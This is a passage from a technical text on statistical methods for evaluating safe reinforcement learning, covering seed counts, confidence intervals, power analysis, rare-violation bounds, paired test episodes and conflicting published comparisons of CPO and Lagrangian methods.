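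Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, estimated how often a test finds a difference between identical algorithms. They first compared two supposed algorithms on HalfCheetah with five seeds each and found a significant difference (p = 0.031), although both were the same program. They then took 42 runs of one algorithm, repeatedly drew two random groups from them and tested for a difference. At a nominal error rate of 5%, a test should find a false difference in one of 20 comparisons. With five runs per group, a test based on the bootstrap, described below, found one about twice as often. The rate for Welch's t-test, which allows the two methods' results to vary by different amounts, was only slightly above 5%.

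### The training run is the unit

A claim that one method is safer than another is about the policies each method tends to produce, and a training run yields only one such policy. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares a trained agent to one laboratory rat and the algorithm to the rat's subspecies. Sending the same rat through a maze 300 times measures that rat's performance precisely but provides little information about other rats.

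Suppose the true costs of policies from different runs have a standard deviation of σ_b, and the costs of a single policy's episodes have a standard deviation of σ_w. With n runs and m test episodes per run, the variance of the overall mean is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nm}$$

More test episodes shrink only the second term. If σ_b = 10 and σ_w = 30, three runs with 100 episodes each give a standard error of 6.0. With 10,000 episodes each, it is still 5.8. Ten runs with 30 episodes each also use 300 episodes in total, but give a standard error of 3.6.

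A researcher who treats the 300 episodes from three runs as independent would calculate a standard error of 1.8, less than a third of the correct figure. The right procedure is to average the episodes within each run first, then calculate the standard error from the three averages.

### A bootstrap over seeds

Suppose two methods have five runs each, with these mean episode costs:

| Method | Cost of each run | Mean |
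|---|---|---|
| A | 18, 22, 24, 27, 34 | 25 |
| B | 25, 30, 32, 37, 41 | 33 |

The bootstrap estimates how much the difference of 8 could have varied with other seeds. It uses the observed runs as a stand-in for all the runs that the method could produce:

1. Draw five costs at random from A's five, putting each one back before the next draw. One draw might be 22, 22, 27, 34 and 18, with a mean of 24.6.
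2. Do the same for B.
3. Subtract the first mean from the second and store the difference.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the stored differences.
5. Cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining range is the 95% interval.

Here the bootstrap interval runs from about 1 to 15, which excludes zero and suggests that A is safer. But a t-test on the same ten numbers gives an interval from about −1 to 17, which includes zero. The bootstrap interval is narrower because five runs seldom include the extremes that a method can produce, and resampling cannot add unobserved costs. Colas and colleagues therefore advise against the bootstrap test with fewer than 20 runs and prefer Welch's t-test.

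Combining results from several tasks can help in estimating uncertainty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends computing confidence intervals with a stratified bootstrap, which resamples the runs separately within each task and then computes one overall score. In a check on 26 Atari games, with 200 runs of one algorithm as the reference, the intervals were accurate with ten runs per game but too narrow with three. The paper recommends reporting these intervals instead of p-values, partly because readers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence that two methods are equal.

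### The limits of exact tests

A *permutation test* doesn't assume that costs follow a distribution of any particular shape. If A and B behave identically, the labels on the ten runs are arbitrary. The test reassigns the labels in every possible way and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the observed one. There are 252 ways to label five runs A and five runs B. In the example, ten of them put B at least 8 above A, so the one-sided p-value is 10/252, or 0.04. Counting differences in either direction gives a two-sided p-value of 0.08.

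The number of assignments sets a floor under the p-value:

| Runs per method | Assignments | Smallest one-sided p | Smallest two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.014 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

With three runs per method, a two-sided rank test comparing two methods cannot reach the usual 5% threshold, even if one method has costs of 1, 2 and 3 and the other has costs of 200, 300 and 400. A t-test can give a smaller p-value, but only by assuming a roughly normal distribution, and three runs per method are too few to confirm that assumption.

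Comparing methods on several tasks requires more seeds. A common correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so with eight tasks a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.00625 for each. Five runs per method are then too few for a two-sided permutation test to reach significance, however large the difference between methods.

### Planning the number in advance

*Power analysis* works out how many runs a study needs to have a good chance of detecting a difference of a given size. For a two-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detection, the number of runs per method is roughly

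$$n \approx 16\,\Big(\frac{s}{\delta}\Big)^2$$

Here s is the standard deviation of cost between runs and δ is the true difference between the methods. Halving the difference requires four times as many runs. With s = 10, a more exact calculation gives:

| True difference in cost | Runs per method |
|---|---|
| 20 | 6 |
| 10 | 17 |
| 5 | 64 |
| 2 | 394 |

Colas and colleagues used power analysis to decide how many seeds to run when comparing two variants of DDPG on HalfCheetah. In a pilot study with five seeds per variant, the average returns were 3,523 and 4,905, but Welch's test found no significant difference (p = 0.1). Power analysis showed that a study of this size would miss a true difference as large as the observed one (1,382) about 51% of the time, compared with 19% for ten seeds. They ran ten, and the difference was significant (p = 0.0037). These error rates are for a one-sided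 test, which assumes that the researcher knows beforehand which variant should be better. A two-sided test would have needed about 13 seeds.

The pilot study can mislead because small samples tend to underestimate the standard deviation. Colas and colleagues give an example in which the study needs 17 runs per method, but an unlucky five-run pilot gives an estimate of seven. They recommend 20 runs for the pilot and more runs in the main study than the formula prescribes. That is often more than a laboratory can do, but even with a rough guess for s, the formula shows whether five runs have a realistic chance of answering the question.

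### The CRAX seed study

Tomilin and colleagues' simulator was fast enough that they could measure the effect of adding seeds directly. They trained eight methods with 20 seeds each on all eight Level 1 tasks. For each number of seeds, they calculated half the width of the 95% confidence interval as a percentage of the mean. On average, this was about 90% with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. Adding more seeds after that reduced it only slowly, and they chose ten for their main results.

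Much of the steep early improvement comes from the formula for the interval. A t-interval extends on each side of the mean by a multiplier times s/√n, and the multiplier is large when few runs are available to estimate s. If s is 10 throughout, the interval narrows as follows:

| Runs | Multiplier | Interval around the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.7 | ±90 |
| 3 | 4.3 | ±25 |
| 5 | 2.8 | ±12 |
| 10 | 2.3 | ±7 |
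| 20 | 2.1 | ±5 |

Going from three training runs to five halves the width of the confidence interval, and CRAX shows a similar reduction. Going from five runs to 20 again cuts the width by more than half, but requires 15 more runs.

The averages also hide large differences between tasks. With ten seeds, the interval was about 5% of the mean on Point Goal and Point Circle, but about 30% on Point Push, Spider Lift (in which a six-legged robot must keep some feet off the ground) and Walker Pathway. With 20 seeds, the interval was still about 30% on the hardest tasks, because runs occasionally failed to learn a useful policy.

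On Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results and the next 17 varied much more. A reader cannot detect this from the three-seed interval alone.

CRAX's uncertainty percentages also can't be used directly to judge safety. Each one averages over all eight methods and over both reward and cost, so the interval for cost alone may be wider or narrower. Relative width is also a poor guide to whether a policy meets a cost limit. If the limit is 25, a policy with a cost of 2 ± 1 clearly meets it despite an uncertainty of 50%, while a policy with a cost of 24 and an uncertainty of 22% may not, because its cost could be anywhere from about 19 to 29.

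### What a mean over seeds hides

Suppose five runs of a method end with costs of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 100. The mean is 20, so the method passes a limit of 25, even though one of the five runs produced a policy with four times the permitted cost. Someone who trains the method once and deploys the result gets either a perfectly safe policy or a very unsafe one, never one with a cost of 20.

A published mean can be within the safety limit even when one run far exceeds it. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports a cost of 0.68 ± 1.18 over three seeds on the task DroneRun, where the limit is 1, and marks the method as safe. If the second number is the standard deviation between runs, then two runs must have had almost no cost and the third about 2, twice the limit, because costs can't be negative. With six seeds, the result was 0.74 ± 0.67, so the mean was still within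 the limit but the spread extended beyond it.

The *interquartile mean*, which Agarwal and colleagues propose for summarising a benchmark, makes this problem worse. It drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. This has clear advantages for returns on a large set of games, because one game with an enormous score cannot dominate the result, and the interquartile mean needs fewer runs than the median to detect the same improvement. For the five costs above, however, it drops the 100 and one of the zeros and reports a cost of 0.

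The interquartile mean can hide disastrous policies even when results are pooled across tasks. With eight tasks and five seeds, each method has 40 results, and the interquartile mean drops the ten with the highest costs. A method could therefore produce one disastrous policy on every task, eight in all, without affecting its score.

Patterson and colleagues make the same objection with results for DQN, a deep version of Q-learning. In nearly every environment they tried, a small share of DQN agents failed catastrophically. In Cliff World, for example, some learned to jump off the cliff at the start of every episode. Dropping such runs, they argue, ignores the algorithm's shortcomings. They think the interquartile mean is most useful across collections of environments, where some tasks are trivial and others nearly impossible. They report that its proponents told them in correspondence that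 this was the original intention.

Rare failures are also easy to miss. On the PuddleWorld task, about 5% of DQN runs did very badly, so a set of ten runs has a 60% chance of including none of them. In Patterson and colleagues' example, all ten runs went well, and four of the intervals calculated from them missed the true average. In this case, about 20 runs were enough for an accurate bootstrap interval and about 30 for an accurate average.

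If each run fails independently with a fixed probability, the chance of seeing no failure is easy to calculate:

| Share of runs that fail | None in 3 runs | None in 5 | None in 10 | None in 20 | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51% | 33% | 11% | 1% | 14 |
| 10% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 29 |
| 5% | 86% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 97% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 299 |

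Results from three seeds give very little information about rare bad runs. Even with no failures in ten runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 26%.

The simplest remedy is to publish the cost of every run, which takes one line per method for five or ten seeds. If space allows only a few numbers, a paper should report the mean or interquartile mean with the share of runs over the limit, the highest cost and the mean excess, calculating each run's excess before averaging. In the example above, the last three are 20%, 100 and 15. The share should also have a confidence interval, because one failure in five runs is compatible with true failure rates from about 0.5% to 72%.

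With many runs, a graph can show the whole distribution. Agarwal and colleagues recommend *performance profiles*, which plot the share of runs that score above each value. In a profile of cost, the height at 25 would be the share of runs that break the constraint. Patterson and colleagues also describe *tolerance intervals*, which estimate the range containing, say, 90% of all runs. Unlike a confidence interval for the mean, a tolerance interval doesn't shrink to zero width as runs are added, because the runs themselves still vary.

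### Adding seeds until a difference appears

A researcher who finds an unclear result with five seeds may run five more and test again. Each new test is another chance of a false positive, as it is when a researcher extends a run after a bad reading. If two methods are identical and the researcher tests at the 5% level after 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 seeds, stopping at the first significant result, they will find a false difference about 14% of the time.

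Stopping after too few seeds can also hide a difference in safety. A researcher who wants to show that a faster method is "no less safe" has an incentive to run few seeds, because wide intervals almost always overlap. To support that claim, the whole interval for the difference in safety should lie within a margin chosen beforehand, as in the plateau test.

Reporting only the best of the finished runs makes a method look safer than it is. Henderson and colleagues found papers that did this. If a method has a true average cost of 30 and a standard deviation of 10 between runs, the best five of ten runs will have an average cost of about 22.6, so a method that exceeds the cost limit can appear to meet it. Runs that crashed or diverged also belong in the results, unless the researcher wrote down a rule for excluding them before the experiment and applies it to every method.

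Mathieu and colleagues designed AdaStop so that researchers can add seeds without inflating the error rate. Before starting, the researcher fixes N, the number of new runs per method in each round; K, the maximum number of rounds; and α, the overall error rate. After each round, AdaStop performs a permutation test on all the runs so far, reshuffling labels only within each round. Each test has an error rate of about α/K, so the total over all rounds is at most α. The comparison stops as soon as the difference is significant. If that hasn't happened after K rounds, the researcher reports that the study found no difference.

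With N = 5, K = 6 and α = 0.05, the first test has a threshold of about 0.008. Five runs per method can reach this threshold only if every run of one method beats every run of the other. The first round therefore detects only very clear differences, and later rounds test for less clear ones.

Mathieu and colleagues tested AdaStop on existing HalfCheetah results for the algorithms SAC and TD3. With N = 4 and K = 5, it detected the difference 82% of the time and used 12 runs per method on average. Tests with a fixed number of runs needed 15 for about the same detection rate. Mathieu and colleagues advise planning for at least 30 runs (N × K ≥ 30), although a clear difference will end the comparison sooner.

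AdaStop's error guarantee is exact when the two methods have the same distribution of scores, but only approximate when they have the same mean and different distributions. In one simulation, the first method's scores clustered around a single value, while the second method's were slightly lower in 90% of runs and much higher in the other 10%. The means were equal, but AdaStop declared a difference up to 20% of the time. If the scores measure harm, the second method has rare disastrous runs. A small sample often contains none of them, which makes the method look safer than it is.

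Another approach is to keep adding seeds until the interval is narrow enough, such as ±3, whichever method is ahead. This rule doesn't directly favour either method, but it needs a minimum number of runs. Without one, it could have stopped on Reacher Reach and Point Push after three seeds that agreed by chance.

### Five seeds or a thousand

CRAX's finding that seeds beyond the fifth bring small gains seems to conflict with Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), who argue in *Position* that reliable rankings can need hundreds or thousands of seeds. They studied eight standard algorithms on 14 classic environments, which are small enough to run each algorithm about 334,000 times in each environment. Treating those runs as ground truth, they simulated 1,000 smaller studies at each of several sizes, from 10 to 1,000 seeds, and checked whether each study's intervals were correct and could identify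 the best algorithm.

When each environment had equal weight, the 95% intervals for the overall scores were still about 0.15 wide at 100 seeds, on a scale from roughly 0 to 1. For general benchmarks, Jordan and colleagues advise against relying on bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 seeds per combination. Finding the top algorithm could take 1,000 seeds or more, unless one algorithm dominated the others in every environment.

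Tomilin and colleagues measured how fast the interval for a typical result narrows, while Jordan and colleagues asked when the intervals of close competitors stop overlapping. CRAX's figures imply similarly large seed counts when the goal is to rank methods. If its intervals are t-intervals, a width of ±5% with ten seeds implies a standard deviation between runs of about 7% of the mean, and ±30% implies about 42%. The power formula then gives about nine seeds to detect a 10% difference between two methods on the easiest tasks, and nearly 280 on the hardest.

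Five seeds are therefore enough to show that plain PPO, with a cost of 100, is less safe than a method with a cost of 25, provided the runs are reasonably consistent. They cannot rank two Lagrangian methods whose costs both settle near the limit. Even 100 seeds may not be enough to separate such methods, and any difference would hardly matter to a user. Reporting them as tied is more accurate than naming a winner.

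Jordan and colleagues conclude that researchers should not rely on benchmark rankings alone to evaluate an algorithm, and should also run smaller, controlled experiments on how it works. In safe reinforcement learning, for example, an experiment could test whether a change to the multiplier's update reduces the swings in cost. That effect may be large enough to detect in a few runs, even if the change's influence on the final ranking is too small to detect that way.

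Faster simulators make it practical to run more seeds on some tasks. Tomilin and colleagues can train PPO for 500 million steps on Reacher Reach in 13 minutes on a single GPU, so 50 runs take about 11 hours. If each run takes a day, a researcher limited to 60 runs could give three seeds to each of four methods on five tasks, or 15 seeds to each of two methods on two tasks. The first plan covers more methods and tasks, but with three runs per method, no two-sided permutation test between two methods on a single task could reach the 5% significance level.

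## Testing the trained policy

After choosing which checkpoint to report, the researcher still has to measure how often that policy is unsafe. Many papers report the cost from the training log, which reflects the training process rather than the policy a user would install.

### Training cost and test cost

PPO-Lagrangian updates the policy after each batch, so the policy saved at the end produced none of the episodes in the log. An average over the last 100 episodes mixes several earlier policies, all of which were still exploring at random. Most tests switch this exploration off. The test cost can be higher or lower than the logged cost, and both happened in the FormulaOne runs described earlier.

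Other parts of the system may also change between training and testing. In the box-pushing method of Yang and colleagues, a planner weighs obstacle avoidance against reaching the next subgoal. They fix that weight during training to save computing time and encourage exploration, but at test time the planner adjusts it and causes fewer violations. Logged returns can also be misleading. Tetteh and Fleming add a bonus from an image model to the training reward, so they compare methods on the environment's own reward.

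Researchers can track safety during training by running separate test episodes, as *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* does for its cost curves. *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for operating electricity grids, keeps this monitoring separate from the final test. In its transmission task, it runs eight monitoring episodes every 100,000 steps and 50 final test episodes for each trained policy. The separation matters if researchers use the monitoring results to choose a checkpoint, because the final result then needs fresh episodes.

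### Test settings

The tester can sample actions from the policy's probabilities, as in training, or always take the most likely action (for continuous controls, usually the mean). Suppose one decision in each episode determines whether the cost exceeds the limit, and the policy gives the safe action a probability of 90%. Sampling then gives a violation rate of 10%, and always taking the most likely action gives 0%. If the policy instead gives the unsafe action a probability of 60%, the rates are 60% and 100%.

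*Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) has an example of the second kind. A policy trained on recorded data wrongly rates an unsafe action as best and gives it a probability of 0.5. The action has a cost of 10, so the expected cost is 5 with sampling and 10 without.

A Lagrangian method adjusts its multiplier using the cost of sampled actions. It does not directly adjust the cost of the most likely actions towards the limit, so a policy with a cost of 25 in training may have a much higher or lower cost when tested on its most likely actions. The test should choose actions by the same rule as the deployed system, and use that rule for every method unless their deployed versions differ.

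The ranking of two methods can reverse depending on whether actions are sampled from the policy or the most likely action is always taken. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, extracted simple rules from eight trained policies and combined them into one controller for Acrobot, a swinging two-link arm with no safety constraint. Where rules conflicted, the controller followed the one with the highest confidence. This did worse than choosing among the conflicting rules at random when the rules were extracted from sampled actions, but better when they were extracted from the most likely actions.

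Researchers also choose whether to test on a fixed set of scenarios or fresh ones. A fixed set makes tests repeatable, but the violation rate describes only those scenarios. If the policy and the simulator are both deterministic, running ten layouts 100 times each gives ten distinct results, not 1,000. Testing ten training runs on the same 50 layouts gives 500 episodes but only 50 layouts, so an unusually easy set lowers every run's violation rate. Fresh scenarios avoid this but add noise to comparisons between methods. A fixed set also becomes less useful as a test if researchers keep consulting it while they develop a method.

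Testing on scenarios from the training pool tends to underestimate the violation rate in new situations, because the policy may have learned those scenarios' particular features. Seeds outside the training range can still produce training scenarios. In *Seeing Before Colliding*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested driving policies in MetaDrive on seeds from 10,000 upwards, which they regarded as held out. They had enlarged the default pool of 100 scenarios to 10,000 after noticing that the default made test and training scenarios overlap. In their later paper, they report that every test seed still maps into the training pool. If a simulator chooses the scenario by dividing the seed by the number of scenarios and taking the remainder, seed 10,000 becomes scenario 0 with either pool size. Comparing the starting layouts instead of the seed numbers would reveal the overlap.

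Pan and colleagues separate their data by date. They train the transmission task on British electricity data from April to December 2025 and test it on January to March 2026. They also run stress tests under conditions harsher than those in training. These are the shares of time steps with an overloaded line:

| Test | Plain PPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out period | 36% | 6% |
| Demand raised by 15% | 41% | 9% |
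| Line capacity cut to 85% | 49% | 16% |

PPO-Lagrangian remains the safer method throughout, but its advantage shrinks from a factor of six to a factor of three.

The simulator can carry state over from one episode to the next. MetaDrive can draw new traffic at every reset, independently of the scenario seed, so two policies tested on the same seed may meet different cars. Tetteh and Fleming therefore fix the traffic and start a new simulator for every episode. Otherwise, the violation rate may depend on the order of the episodes. An easy check is to run one policy twice on the same seeds, always taking its most likely action and reversing the order of the seeds the second time. If the results for any seed differ, the seed does not fully determine the episode.

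Papers seldom discuss when a test episode ends, but this can decide whether a method passes. Yang and colleagues tested their final policies in two ways. In the first test, the episode stopped when the box reached its goal. In the second, a new goal appeared each time the box reached one, and the episode continued to 1,000 steps. On PointPush1, CPO had a cost of 5.0 in the first test and 16.5 in the second. They mark costs above 10 as unsafe, so CPO passes only the first test. In that test, it finished the task in 77% of episodes, which ended them early and left less time for violations.

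This does not explain all of the differences. On CarPush2, PPO-Lagrangian's cost was 54.0 in the first test and 4.2 in the second, although it finished the task in only 1% of episodes. Each test ran 50 episodes per policy, with four training seeds, and a few episodes with very high costs can largely determine the average.

### Rare violations

Many of the costs that Yang and colleagues report for their own method are exactly zero. How much a clean record proves depends on the number of episodes. If a policy's true violation rate is p, it completes n independent episodes without a violation with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

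$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The table adds the exact bound for a test with one violation:

| Test episodes | Upper bound, no violations | Upper bound, one violation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.05% |

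Fifty episodes without a violation are therefore compatible with a violation rate of almost 6%. Yang and colleagues also tested their method and TRPO-Lagrangian on a real robot arm, using ten layouts for each, and neither had a violation. That result is compatible with a violation rate of 26% for both methods.

Comparing two low rates takes far more episodes than bounding one. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of episodes per method is roughly

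$$n \approx 7.85\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

| True violation rates | Episodes per method |
|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | 200 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,300 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 23,500 |

When two policies with true violation rates of 1% and 2% are each tested for 50 episodes, the safer one has fewer violations in only 47% of comparisons. The two tie in 35%, and the less safe policy has fewer violations in the remaining 18%.

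These calculations assume that the episodes are independent draws from the test conditions, and they apply to the particular policies tested, not to the training method. In the tests by Yun and colleagues, SAC with a high fixed penalty for violations completed all 10,000 lane-keeping episodes safely. That puts the average violation rate of the ten policies tested below about 0.03%. A prediction about an eleventh training run rests on only ten policies, and ten without a violation are still consistent with up to 26% of runs producing an unsafe policy.

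### More seeds or more episodes

The same tests show that a large number of episodes can be misleading. If all 10,000 lane-keeping episodes were independent, SAC-Lagrangian's safety rate of 30% would have a 95% interval from 29% to 31%. Yun and colleagues instead calculated an interval for the typical training run (the interquartile mean over seeds), which was 0% to 66.7%. For model predictive shielding, whose ten policies behaved almost alike, the corresponding interval was 97.5% to 98.2%.

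The two-level variance formula from the previous section, σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nm), can also show how to divide a fixed budget between training runs (n) and test episodes per run (m). As before, σ_b is the standard deviation between runs and σ_w the one between episodes. Suppose a run takes T steps to train and each test episode takes e steps. A budget of B steps then pays for n = B/(T + me) runs, and the variance becomes

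$$\frac{1}{B}\Big(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{m}\Big)(T + me), \qquad \text{which is smallest at}\quad m^{*} = \frac{\sigma_w}{\sigma_b}\sqrt{\frac{T}{e}}$$

With σ_b = 10, σ_w = 30, 10 million training steps and test episodes of 1,000 steps, m* is 3 × 100 = 300. Testing then takes only 3% as many steps as training. A budget of 103 million steps could pay for any of these plans:

| Training runs | Test episodes per run | Standard error of mean cost |
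|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10,600 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 2,875 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 300 | 3.2 |

Testing ten runs for 30 episodes each would save 2.7 million steps, too few for another run, and raise the standard error to 3.6. For the same budget, any number of episodes per run between 100 and 1,000 gives a variance within 5% of the minimum.

The same reasoning applies to violation rates, but rare violations may need more test episodes than mean cost does. Extra episodes can't make up for too few seeds. Suppose two methods have true average violation rates of 2% and 1%, and the rates of individual runs vary around these averages with a standard deviation of one percentage point. With five runs per method, the difference has a standard error of at least 0.63 points, however many episodes are used. The true difference of one point is only 1.6 times that, so the comparison would usually miss it. Detecting it reliably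 would take about 17 runs per method, even with unlimited test episodes.

The formula requires an estimate of σ_b, and short tests inflate that estimate. If σ_w is 30 and each run gets m = 10 test episodes, the run averages have a standard deviation of 9.5 even when every run produced an equally safe policy. Subtracting σ_w²/m from the variance of the run averages corrects for this.

Clary and colleagues pointed out in their 2019 study of Atari agents that variation between games can be mistaken for differences between seeds. For one combination of game and algorithm, all ten seeds had similar score distributions, but playing only a few games with each would have made the seeds look different. On Breakout, PPO agents' scores covered nearly the whole range possible in the first level, even though their mean of 209.3 had a standard error of only 3.2. If that standard error was calculated over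 all 1,000 games, the standard deviation was about 100.

The two clusters of scores on Q\*bert appeared within single agents, so more games with one agent would reveal them. Space Invaders also had two clusters, but they appeared when the scores of all ten agents were pooled, so a researcher who tested one agent could have missed them. Clary and colleagues recommend running each trained agent many times and publishing the distribution of scores for several seeds, since extra games take far less computation than extra training. Their agents played games without a safety constraint, but the advice applies equally to the cost measured in safety benchmarks.

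### The same episodes for every method

If two policies face the same layouts, an unusually crowded layout raises both costs and largely cancels out of the difference. Statisticians call this technique *common random numbers*, and *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) traces it back to work by Kahn and Marshall in 1953. For two policies whose episode costs both have standard deviation σ_w and have correlation ρ across shared episodes, the variance of the difference in mean cost is

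$$\frac{2\sigma_w^2(1-\rho)}{m}$$

With σ_w = 30 and 100 episodes, the standard error is 4.2 if ρ = 0, 3.0 if ρ = 0.5 and 1.9 if ρ = 0.8. Pairing can also increase the standard error. If one policy always passes obstacles on the left and the other on the right, a layout that is hard for one may be easy for the other. At ρ = −0.3, the standard error rises to 4.8. *Luck Is Not Skill* gives a counterexample to the general claim that pairing reduces variance.

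The episodes where only one policy fails provide the useful information for comparing violation rates. Suppose two policies run on the same 200 layouts. Policy A exceeds the limit on 12 and policy B on 20, including ten layouts where both do. That leaves two layouts where only A fails and ten where only B fails. If the policies were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would occur 3.9% of the time. A test that ignored the pairing would compare 6% with 10% and give a p-value of about 0.14.

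Giving both policies the same starting seed may not give them the same random events. If the simulator takes its random numbers from one long sequence, a policy that triggers an extra draw shifts every later draw. The schedule in *Luck Is Not Skill* attaches each draw to a labelled event, so the same event gets the same draw in every episode of a group. The consequences can still differ, because the policies may have reached different situations by then. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a similar paired test for language-model agents, in which both agents get the same task state and the same responses from outside services, while each model generates its text independently.

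Several current protocols pair episodes, with different limits on what they can show. Liu runs every policy on the same 100 held-out episodes and resamples the per-episode differences between policies to get an interval. The interval applies only to the policies tested, and Liu makes no claim about variation between seeds because eight seeds are too few. Tetteh and Fleming could not pair episodes in the Bullet car task because the simulator has no working way to set the seed. They ran 200 episodes per policy there, compared with 50 in MetaDrive.

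Pan and colleagues match episodes by training seed and episode number, then use a sign-flip test, which reverses the sign of randomly chosen differences to see how large the average difference could be by chance. Five seeds with 50 episodes each give 250 differences, but these come from only five pairs of trained policies. If the test flips each difference separately, it treats them as independent and can make a difference between methods look too certain. Flipping all the differences from a training seed together would avoid this, but five seeds allow only 32 sign patterns, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value would be 0.06.

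Pairing episodes doesn't remove the variation between training runs. In the plan with ten runs and 300 episodes each, the difference between two methods has a variance of 20.6 without pairing and 20.1 with pairing at a correlation of 0.8. Pairing helps most when comparing two finished policies, or when only a few episodes can be run, as on a real robot.

Some researchers pair training runs by giving both methods the same seeds. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) proves that this reduces the variance of the estimated difference when the two methods' results are positively correlated across seeds. Its evidence comes from an economic simulation with several learning agents, and the correlation may be weaker in robot tasks, where the two methods' experience soon diverges. Pairing also leaves fewer degrees of freedom for estimating the variance. With five seeds per method, a paired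 t-test has four instead of eight, which widens the confidence interval by a fifth. Pairing therefore gives a narrower interval only if the correlation exceeds about 0.3.

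## Published comparisons that reversed or failed to repeat

Two papers that share an author, Joshua Achiam, compared the same two families of methods in 2017 and 2019 and reached opposite conclusions about which family keeps to the cost limit. The papers differ in so many choices that no single cause stands out. Later studies include clearer cases, in which the ranking changed after researchers altered only one or two things or just repeated the training.

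### Constrained policy optimization against Lagrangian methods

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, introduced CPO as an alternative to Lagrangian methods. A Lagrangian method carries its multiplier over from one update to the next, so the penalty lags behind the cost. CPO works out a new one at every update:

1. Estimate from the latest batch how reward and cost would respond to a small change in the policy.
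2. Find the change that promises the most reward while the predicted cost stays within the limit and the new policy stays close to the old one.
3. Shrink the step if the batch suggests that it would break the constraint.
4. If no permitted change satisfies the constraint, take a step that only reduces cost.

For an idealised version of this update, they proved a bound on the cost of the next policy:

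$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here δ caps the distance between the two policies, and γ is the discount factor. ε is the change in expected future cost, in the worst state, if the agent follows the new policy for one step and the old one afterwards. With the published settings (δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995), the factor in front of ε is about 5,600. Even an ε of 0.01 would allow an excess of 56, and the highest limit in the experiments was 10. The theorem's bound is therefore too loose to show which method is safer in practice.

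In the experiments, simulated robots ran in a circle without leaving a safe strip, or gathered apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit on all five combinations of robot and task. The Lagrangian method often corrected too much or too little. On one task, its cost stayed near the limit until around iteration 350, when the robot learned to run and the cost spiked. The Lagrangian method usually satisfied the constraint by the end of training, so a table of final costs would have shown a smaller difference between the methods.

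Two years later, Ray and colleagues found the reverse in Safety Gym. CPO's average excess over the cost limit was 0.593 of plain PPO's, compared with 0.026 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.018 for TRPO-Lagrangian. In an environment where plain PPO has a cost of 100, those ratios correspond to costs of about 69, 27 and 26. CPO's cost rate during training was also the highest of the three, at 0.646 of plain PPO's and more than twice that of either Lagrangian method. Ray and colleagues note the contradiction with the earlier result. Measuring final cost instead of cost during training doesn't explain it, because CPO did worst of the three on both.

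| | 2017 paper | Safety Gym, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Circle and Gather, 5 combinations | 18 environments |
| Episode length | 15 to 1,000 steps | 1,000 steps |
| Cost limit | 0.1 to 10 | 25 |
| Seeds | 5 or 10 | 3 |
| Hidden layers of the policy network | 64 and 32 units | 256 and 256 units |
| Cost signal for CPO | Cost plus predicted risk on 4 of 5 combinations | Cost only |
| Basis of comparison | How closely the cost curve follows the limit | Final excess and cost rate |

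Ray and colleagues suspect that approximation errors prevent CPO from meeting the constraint, and infer that their environments are harder than earlier ones. The results for each robot only partly fit this explanation. With Doggo, CPO's constraint violation was 1.065 times that of plain PPO, which ignores cost, so CPO was no safer. But CPO also did badly with the two simpler robots, where the ratio was 0.353 for Point and 0.361 for Car.

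The "predicted risk" in the table came from a network that estimated the chance of entering an unsafe state soon. Ray and colleagues left this network out, but that probably isn't the main cause of the gap, because CPO came close to satisfying the constraint without it in 2017. Tuning is harder to rule out. Achiam and colleagues tried two step sizes for the multiplier, 0.001 and 0.01, and reported the better one. Ray and colleagues tuned each class of algorithm by hand and warn that their results may not show any algorithm at its best. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large across 54 runs per method.

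Later papers support both sides. *Accelerated Primal-Dual Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reused a Gather task from the 2017 paper, and the ordinary Lagrangian method again failed to enforce the constraint. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020), which introduced FOCOPS, has ten seeds per method on tasks where a robot must run without breaking a speed limit. These are the final costs with 95% confidence intervals:

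| Robot | Limit | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 103.1 | 100.3 ± 0.7 | 107.8 ± 1.2 | 98.8 ± 1.8 |
| HalfCheetah | 152.0 | 150.1 ± 1.4 | 164.9 ± 2.4 | 151.5 ± 1.9 |
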